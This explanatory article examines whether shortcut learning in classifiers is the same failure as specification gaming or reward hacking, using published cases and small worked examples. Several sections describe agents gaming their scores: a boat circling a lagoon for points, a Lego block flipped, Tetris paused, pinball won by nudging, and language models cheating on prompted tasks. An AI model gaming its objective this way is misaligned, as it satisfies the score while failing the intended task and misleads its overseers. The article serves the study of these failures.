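# Do shortcuts learned by neural networks count as specification gaming or reward hacking?

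## What do "shortcut", "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its designers define a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network scores well. The designers hope that a network with a good score also does what they intended, but training often produces one that does something else and scores just as well or better. Researchers who study image and text classifiers tend to call this shortcut learning, while those who study agents that play games or control robots tend to call it specification gaming or reward hacking. They disagree about whether these names cover one failure or several. The answer affects the remedy, because someone who blames the score will rewrite it, while someone who blames the training examples will collect better ones.

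### A classifier and a boat

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberately easy task, telling a picture of a star from a picture of a moon. Half of the 4,000 training images showed a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and half showed a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, reached 100% accuracy in training. Its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, on 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use the shapes' position instead of their appearance. A convolutional network, which runs the same small filters over the whole image and then averages the results, scored 100% on both sets because that design makes position hard to use.

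The other case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

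In both cases, the system scored very well without learning what people would call the task. But in the boat game, circling earned more points than racing, which was the intended behaviour. In the star task, a network that classified by shape would have had the same perfect accuracy as the one that classified by location. The score was correct for each of the 4,000 images but did not distinguish between these two very different networks. The boat also misbehaved in the game it trained on, where anyone watching could see it, while the star classifier looked faultless until somebody moved the stars. Much of the dispute over names is about how much weight these differences deserve.

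### What training scores, and on which data

The training objective is the score that training improves. It can be a loss, which measures error and the training lowers, or a reward, which measures success and the training raises. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat the two words as roughly equivalent, with usage depending on the setting. "Loss" is the usual word in supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the examples don't come with right answers. Instead, an agent acts in an environment and collects reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

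The star network trained on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. For *N* images *x* with correct labels *y*, it is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and the sum runs over all the images. A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and a probability close to 0 adds a large penalty. Only these output probabilities appear in the formula. The computation that leads from the pixels to the probability, the network's mechanism, appears nowhere in it.

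The training examples matter as much as the formula. The training distribution is the process that produces these examples, which here is an image generator that never puts a star in the top left. Researchers usually hold back some examples at random and test the network on those. Such a test set follows the same distribution as the training set (it is "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), so it shares any quirk that the training set has. The star network does well on new images from this generator because the stars appear in the same corners as in training. The 51.0% figure came from an out-of-distribution test, whose conditions differ systematically from those of training.

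### Where shortcuts sit among decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrive at their definition of a shortcut by elimination. They begin with all possible decision rules, meaning every way of assigning a label to an image, and most of these are useless. Inside that class lie the rules that get the training images right. Inside that one lie the rules that also get new images from the same distribution right, which removes the rules that merely overfit. The innermost class holds the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change. Shortcuts occupy the space just outside it: they pass every test on similar data and fail on different data. For the star task it looks like this:

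| Rule | Training images | New images, same corners | Shapes anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training images | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

A network could also have counted white pixels instead of using location, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Changing the shapes' sizes would expose this shortcut, but moving them might not. An out-of-distribution test catches shortcuts whose cues no longer predict the correct label, but it can miss others.

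Nothing in the training images makes shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Three of them write in *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient, that location and shape were both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), makes this dependence on the beholder part of a formal definition. A task maps input features to a target, and the relevant features are those that matter for solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between another feature and the target is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which the waterbirds mostly have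 water behind them. The background is spurious if the goal is to classify the bird, but if the goal is to classify the habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious. The same network trained on the same data could therefore count as using a shortcut for one goal and not for the other.

This definition covers input-cue shortcuts, where a network relies on the wrong evidence. It does not obviously cover algorithmic shortcuts, where a network uses the right evidence but reaches the answer by a method that nobody planned. The older definition is about decision rules in general, so it can more easily include algorithmic shortcuts, but only if the unplanned method fails in some conditions.

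### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave the usual definition of specification gaming in *Specification gaming* (2020), as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the red block up and placing it on the blue one, which is hard, the agent flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top. The group blames such behaviour on the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which they think worked well.

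Krakovna and colleagues also use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. If the environment is part of the specification, one could argue that a classifier's training images are too, and that a network that exploits the corners of the star dataset has therefore satisfied a literal specification. Krakovna and colleagues have reinforcement learning in mind and do not draw that conclusion, but their wording allows it. They also describe unexpected solutions as a spectrum. At the desirable end they put Move 37, which startled human experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, and they know of no objective way to separate solutions like that from the flipped block.

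The standard account of "reward hacking" is slightly older and comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses the term for cases where the designer's objective function allows a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the spirit of what the designer wanted. One hypothetical example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. The paper gives several causes, two of which matter here. First, designers often have to reward what a sensor can detect because they can't directly measure the real state of the office. Second, a measure that correlates with success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once something optimises it hard, which is Goodhart's law. For example, clean offices use a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses may pour it down the drain.

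Many authors make no distinction between "specification gaming" and "reward hacking". The OpenAI post on the boat refers readers to *Concrete Problems* for more on the same issue, and Krakovna and colleagues use the same boat as an example of specification gaming. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "reward gaming". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, has "unhackable" as its central technical term. Course slides from the University of Illinois (2026) give "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, then add "clever Hans". Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was picking up cues from the questioners' faces. In machine learning his name normally refers to shortcut learning, so the slides group all three ideas together.

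### Proxy objectives and proxy features

Some of this merging comes from the word "proxy", which has two uses. In one, it means a proxy objective, a measurable score that somebody optimises in place of what they want, such as points instead of winning a race. OpenAI used the word this way when it blamed the boat's behaviour on "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and the 2022 paper uses it this way in its opening remark that optimising a proxy can lead to unintended outcomes.

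A proxy feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well on cows by detecting grass, then fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital.

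It is wrong, or at best loose, to say that the cow classifier "optimised a proxy" if the proxy meant is the grass. The loss contains no term for grass, and the network does nothing to produce more of it. The boat agent, by contrast, did increase the number of targets hit. It is therefore a mistake to argue that the classifier is reward hacking because reward hacking is optimising a proxy and the classifier uses a proxy. In the first premise "proxy" means a quantity being optimised, but in the second it means a feature used for prediction.

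A better version of the argument starts from Rudner and Toner's point that image classifiers also have a proxy objective. Designers ask for as few mistakes as possible on a set of training images, as a stand-in for classifying any image correctly. On that view, the cow classifier did well on its proxy objective but failed at what its designers wanted because it relied on the grass. But this argument is too broad, because it applies to every classifier that makes mistakes on new images, including one trained on too few pictures of cows.

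### Which category contains the other?

Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as the form shortcut learning takes in reinforcement learning. Their example is an algorithm that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing. They write that reward functions all too often contain "unexpected shortcuts" that make reward hacking possible.

Counting these behaviors as shortcuts fits a little awkwardly with their own definition, under which a shortcut does well in conditions like those of training and fails when the conditions change. An algorithm that pauses Tetris already fails at Tetris in the game where it learned to pause, and one that circles a lagoon already fails at racing. Both behaviors fit the definition only if doing well means scoring well, and even then the problem is visible without an out-of-distribution test.

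Others treat shortcuts as a kind of specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind post's first author, keeps a public list of specification gaming examples, and Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) picked out two entries that involve no agent. One is a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms that exploited the alternating order in which the two kinds appeared. According to the list's entry, which *How AI Agents Cheat* reproduces, it learned nothing about the images. The other is a skin-cancer classifier that took a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. Both are clear input-cue shortcuts. The leading collection of specification gaming cases therefore includes shortcuts, though their inclusion alone is a weak argument that they belong there.

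Amazon's experimental tool for rating résumés learned from the company's past hiring and marked women down. Geirhos and colleagues discuss it as a shortcut, because the model used gender as a predictive feature and could infer it from the names of women's colleges. Rudner and Toner suggest that it could count as misspecification, because the designers wanted strong candidates but asked for résumés like those of earlier hires. Both descriptions seem right. One difference from the cow example supports Rudner and Toner's description, since the hiring record was a poor guide to who was good, while every picture labelled "cow" did contain a cow.

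So either category can include the other, depending on the criterion used to classify cases. The loosest criterion is intention, which puts the boat and the star classifier in the same category if it is enough that the designers wanted something else. But designers can want an outcome, such as a finished race, or a method, such as classifying by shape, and the star classifier achieved the intended outcome on its training images without using the intended method.

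A formal definition might leave less room for interpretation. The 2022 paper compares pairs of reward functions to determine when one is safe to optimise in place of the other. But to apply this to a classifier, someone has to define the function that represents what the designers actually want.

These failures can also be classified by where the fault lies. Amodei and colleagues put reward hacking under wrong objective functions, and separate it from cases where the objective is correct but the system goes wrong because of insufficient or poorly curated training data. Leike and colleagues similarly divide safety problems into those of specification and those of robustness. The boat and the star classifier then belong in different categories, unless the training data count as part of the specification. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system gets correct feedback but still competently pursues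 an unintended goal in new situations, belongs in the same category as the classifier.

The last criterion is whether the model pursues its score. The star classifier only sorts pictures and can't pursue anything, and some people exclude it for that reason alone. The boat agent may not meet the criterion either, since it may only have a habit of turning in lagoons that the points reinforced. It is also unclear whether task gaming meets it, because that term covers any case where a language model cheats on a task set out in its prompt, whatever led it to cheat.

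## Why do networks learn shortcuts when the objective leaves the mechanism open?

Two networks that give the same probabilities for every training image have the same loss, but they can still differ in two ways.

Networks that meet the training objective equally well can differ in their function, meaning the output they give for every possible input. In the star task, classifying by shape and classifying by location are different functions that agree on all the training images. Networks can also share a function but compute it differently. For example, one program can tell whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit, and another can divide by two and check the remainder. Both give the same answer for every number, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. The training objective therefore doesn't determine which function the network learns or which computation carries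 it out.

Finding inputs on which two functions disagree can take some ingenuity. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Both strategies led to the same turns as long as each colour had its own smell, so the rats' apparent ability to tell colours apart disappeared only when the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a higher ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its score, because people tend to assume that a system which performs like a human also works like one.

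Most research on what training selects is about functions, because experimenters can build inputs on which two rules disagree and see which rule the network follows. Finding out which computation produces a given function requires looking inside the network.

### A worked example with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how training can settle on a shortcut when nothing in the labels favours it. The label *y* is +1 or −1. The model receives a cue, which always equals 2*y* in training, and a shape measurement, which always equals 0.5*y*. The model is a logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single unit. It multiplies the cue by a weight *a* and the shape by a weight *b*, adds the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive. Its margin on a training example is the total multiplied by the label:

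*m* = 2*a* + 0.5*b*

A large positive margin means a confident, correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), which approaches zero as the margin grows.

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to how steeply the loss falls. Here the slope is 2*q* for the cue weight and 0.5*q* for the shape weight, where *q* = 1/(1 + e^*m*) is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Both slopes contain the same *q*, so every step adds four times as much to the cue weight as to the shape weight. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 2 to 0.5 forever. With a learning rate (the multiplier on each step) of 1, training goes like this:

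| Steps | Cue weight | Shape weight | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 2.58 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 2.86 | 0.71 | 6.07 | 0.002 |

The cue has both a larger weight and a larger input than shape. With weights of 2*k* and 0.5*k*, the cue contributes 4*k* to the margin, 16 times shape's 0.25*k*, so it determines the prediction whenever the two conflict. If the cue is +2 or −2 at random in deployment, regardless of the label, it points the wrong way half the time and accuracy falls to 50%.

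A model with all its weight on shape would still get every answer right, and its training loss would also approach zero as the weight grew, but it would need a larger weight. With no weight on the cue, a margin of 1 requires a shape weight of 2. Gradient descent reaches the same margin with weights of about 0.47 on the cue and 0.12 on shape. For weights of a given size, relying on the cue therefore lowers the loss more, and gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

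But neither the size of the weights nor the size of the inputs was part of the task. If someone had recorded shape in different units, making the input 4*y*, the same procedure would have favoured shape by 4 to 1 and the model would have scored 100% in deployment.

This behaviour is general. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on linearly separable data, where some weighted sum of the inputs classifies every training example correctly. They proved that under gradient descent the weights converge to the same direction, whatever their starting values. This is the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The loss has no explicit term that rewards a large margin or small weights.

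Soudry and colleagues add that other algorithms, such as Adam, have other biases. Adam is a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps for each weight separately. In the two-weight model, it would give both weights equal steps. The cue would then outweigh shape by 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, but accuracy in deployment would still be 50%.

### When the cue is sometimes wrong

In the two-weight model, a single training example with its cue reversed would solve the problem, because the maximum-margin solution would then put no weight on the cue. Gradient descent would eventually get close to that solution, but this could take a very long time because the direction of the weights converges only logarithmically in the number of steps.

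A model with many inputs can learn a shortcut and still fit every training example. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always matched the label. Another was ten times as large but matched it only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the large input matched the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model got 100% of the training examples right but under 40% of the test examples. It could have scored 100% on both by using the input that always matched the label.

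The network used the large input for the training examples where it gave the right answer, and memorised the remaining tenth by their noise. The memorised noise did not help with new examples. Test accuracy was about 90% where the large input was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

Puli and colleagues also proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are few enough exceptions, and there are enough noise inputs for the model to memorise those exceptions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes overparameterised models (those with more parameters than they need to fit the data) as especially prone to this memorisation. But the proof also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, and the 300-input model was one of these.

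They then tried losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it, which pushes the model towards equal margins on all examples. In the linear task, only the perfect feature can produce equal margins. The new losses reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. So the choice of loss can affect which rule a model learns, even when the losses treat the same answers as correct.

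### Predictivity and availability

In these examples, "larger" is a crude stand-in for "easier to use". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which a "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature matched it at most that often. They could make the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant before mixing both features into a 100-number input.

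The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did. Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive if it was amplified enough. The bias also grew with network depth in tests where the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature.

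They derived the trade-off mathematically for one type of network, a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The derivation relies on several approximations. If *a* is the amplification of a feature and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. Enough amplification can therefore make up for poor predictivity.

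Hermann and colleagues found no such bias in linear networks, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose model was linear. The difference is probably due to the data. In the data from Hermann and colleagues, the two classes overlap, so no weights get every example right and there is a single best set of finite weights. Doubling an input then halves its weight. In separable data, larger weights can always achieve a lower loss, and the size of an input affects the direction in which the weights grow.

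Hermann and colleagues also tested images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on drawings of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even if the square predicted the label better. In photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, the network used the background more than the statistics justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" scenery. This is good evidence that availability matters in fairly natural images. However, availability is partly a label for whatever predictivity fails to explain. It predicts little unless someone specifies in advance what makes a feature available, as the researchers did with size and colour.

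### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. If the feature's value is above some threshold for every positive example and below it for every negative one, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in bands as the value increases, the boundary needs a piece between each pair of neighbouring bands. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find models that rely on the simpler features.

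Their most striking experiment used images with a handwritten digit, either 0 or 1, in one half and a small colour photograph of a car or a truck in the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the class. The researchers trained four image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Then they replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs had no effect on the classifiers' decisions, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were usable too, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

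The classifiers ignored the photographs altogether, although combining the two halves would have made them more robust. The training objective did not require using the photographs, because the digits already gave the right answer every time.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues built data with one simple feature that was 95% predictive and many complex features that were each 100% predictive. Small networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the simple feature was also present, they relied on it exclusively and their test accuracy was about 95%. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples where the simple feature was misleading, much as the 300-input model did. The researchers tried many combinations of training settings and none fixed this, though they don't rule out that others could.

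Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features in real datasets tend to be simple, which would explain why networks rely on them so often. This is a hypothesis, and they designed their own datasets to have one feature much simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Navigating Shortcuts* mentions evidence that networks sometimes learn a spurious correlation that isn't inherently easier, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

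### Gradient starvation

Simplicity explains which feature a network learns first, but the network could learn the others later. The two-weight model shows why it may not. Every update to the shape weight is multiplied by *q*, the probability the model still gives to the wrong label. *q* starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.11 after one step, mostly because of the cue. After 100 steps the shape weight is about 0.7. Without the cue it would have been about 6.3, because the model would have kept making errors that only shape could correct.

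*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in the case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), proving that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's final response to another. The proof covers two features and two classes, in a regime where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model.

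They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, the Adam optimizer and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

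Their best-known comparison uses coloured digits, which the network must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey versions of the digits got 73.0% on the test. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even perfect digit recognition could only score 75%. Colour was the better predictor in training, and a network that ignored it would have had a worse loss. The crescents and the cars and trucks are therefore much cleaner examples of an objective that leaves the choice open.

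Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that learning stops. Test accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 68.4%, although they had tuned the method using the test conditions. The network still learned colour, but it also learned the digits.

They imagine a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero loss on the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They consider following the arrows harmful only because it removes the training pressure to learn chess. They add that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if new data have the same dominant feature.

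### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way often have different faults, which we wouldn't expect if training always selected the simplest rule. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Because these models score about the same, incidental details, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, determine which one the pipeline returns.

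To detect this, they trained models that differed only in such details and checked that their ordinary test scores were equivalent. Then they stress-tested the models in ways that matter in practice, which might mean comparing performance across groups of people, corrupting the images, or changing one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. They did this with production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and in every application, models with equivalent test scores behaved differently under stress. Even pipelines identical apart from the seed could produce models with different shortcuts.

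D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong rule, as with the coloured digits. A structural problem should harm all the models in much the same way. If some models fail a stress test while others with the same test score pass, the training data can't have required the failure, and a better rule need not lower ordinary test accuracy.

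This is compatible with simplicity bias. Every network finds a feature that is far easier than the others, as the digits were, but chance has more influence when several rules are about equally easy. Geirhos and colleagues similarly attribute the outcome to the architecture, training data, loss and optimiser together, though in the star task the architecture determined it.

### Does scale change the choice?

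More data does not reliably prevent shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets usually contain the same systematic biases as smaller ones, so the shortcuts remain available. Larger networks did not help in the controlled experiments either. Greater depth strengthened the bias toward shortcuts in the small networks that Hermann and colleagues studied. Shah and colleagues found that a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on one simple feature even though 249 complex ones were just as predictive.

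But those experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and they used models far smaller than current language models. Scale could plausibly weaken or strengthen the preference for shortcuts. A larger model may extract difficult features more easily, which would reduce the advantage of the simple ones. It may also memorise the exceptions to a shortcut more easily, which would remove the pressure to learn anything better. We can't tell from small classifiers which effect is larger, so we shouldn't assume that today's largest models have the same preferences to the same degree.

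### Selection without an internal objective

Everything that favoured the cue in the two-weight model happened during training. The cue was a larger number, so changing its weight reduced the loss faster, and gradient descent moved that weight further. The finished model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It does not represent the loss or its own score, and it never compares the cue with shape to choose between them. Gradient descent also drives the model towards the maximum margin, though neither the model nor the loss represents that margin as a goal.

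A shortcut is therefore no evidence that a network represents its training objective, let alone pursues it. The two-weight logistic regression can count as reward hacking if the term requires only that training favoured an unintended way of scoring well, but not if it requires a system that pursues its score. Larger networks may well represent their objectives, but showing that they do takes more evidence than a learned shortcut.

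## What shortcuts have been found inside trained networks?

Most of the shortcuts in the previous section appeared in data that researchers had built to contain them. Others have appeared without being planned, in medical scans, photographs and games. In a few cases, researchers have worked out the computation behind a network's answers. People usually find input-cue shortcuts by changing the cue and seeing the answers get worse. Algorithmic shortcuts can be harder to find, because some of them give the right answer to every possible question.

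Most of the networks in this section are far smaller than current language models, and much of the evidence dates from before 2025.

### A pneumonia classifier and the hospital

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, intending them to look for signs of disease. They had 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

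They scored the networks by AUC, which is the chance that a network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH got these results on scans it had not seen:

| Test scans | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
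| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone because the combined test includes pairs of scans from different hospitals. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without it came from NIH, so in most pairs of one scan with pneumonia and one without, knowing the hospitals is enough to tell which is which. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

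This makes it likely that the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia, but they might have done worse in Indiana for other reasons, such as different patients. So Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia.

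| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a scan's hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and on scans from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network scored better on scans from its training hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital to predict the disease.

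Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia classifier, to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans. This shows that the X-rays contain enough information to identify the hospital, but the evidence that the pneumonia classifier used this information comes from the five training sets. Geirhos and colleagues write as though the pneumonia classifier itself had learned to identify hospitals almost perfectly.

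The separate network relied heavily on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers suggest that the images carry subtle traces of how each hospital takes and processes its scans.

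Testing at a new hospital would not expose every shortcut of this kind. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learned to detect chest tubes could do well at many hospitals, because they all use the same treatment, and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Source tags and blue borders

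Zech and colleagues suspected a particular cue and could design an experiment to test for it. When nobody knows what the cue might be, researchers can check which parts of the input contributed to an answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the network's output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received two-thirds of its input from one unit and a third from another, those units get 4 and 2. Every pixel ends up with a relevance, which researchers can display as a heatmap.

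Researchers compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did very well on photographs of horses. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Apparently nobody had noticed these tags before.

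A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" response but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". This is probably the best-known example of a "Clever Hans" predictor, but people who cite it as a neural network's shortcut are mistaken, because the Fisher vector classifier was the one relying on the tag.

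The neural network had learned a different shortcut, which was to use the padding at the edges of the photographs as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had added this padding because the network needed square images, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

The researchers found this with spectral relevance analysis, after looking through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing it. The method shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. It found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horses. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on source tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

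*Ensuring medical AI safety* points out in its review of detection methods that this kind of grouping works only for cues that occupy a definite place in the image. A source tag is such a cue, but the traces of a hospital that Zech and colleagues found all over their X-rays are not. A heatmap of one of those X-rays might highlight the lungs, which contain both the disease and the traces, so it would not show which of the two the network had used.

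### A pinball agent that never used the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a neural network that had learned to play Atari Video Pinball from the screen, with the game's score as its reward. Pinball players normally hit the ball with flippers, and they can also nudge the table a little. If they nudge too hard, the machine registers a "tilt" and penalises them.

The agent played entirely by nudging the table, without ever causing a tilt. It moved the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to a passage on the left, where the agent could score indefinitely. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the ball, the target passage, and the icons that count the four passes, but not on the flippers. When the last icon changed, the relevance moved to the left-hand passage.

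The paper presents this alongside the horse tag, but the ball and the passages matter for the score, whereas the tag had nothing to do with horses. The agent's strategy was the unintended part. Like the boat in CoastRunners, the agent got its high scores in the game it was supposed to play, without any change of conditions. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect it to fail if someone updates the game to limit nudging, and they point out that a real pinball machine would tilt.

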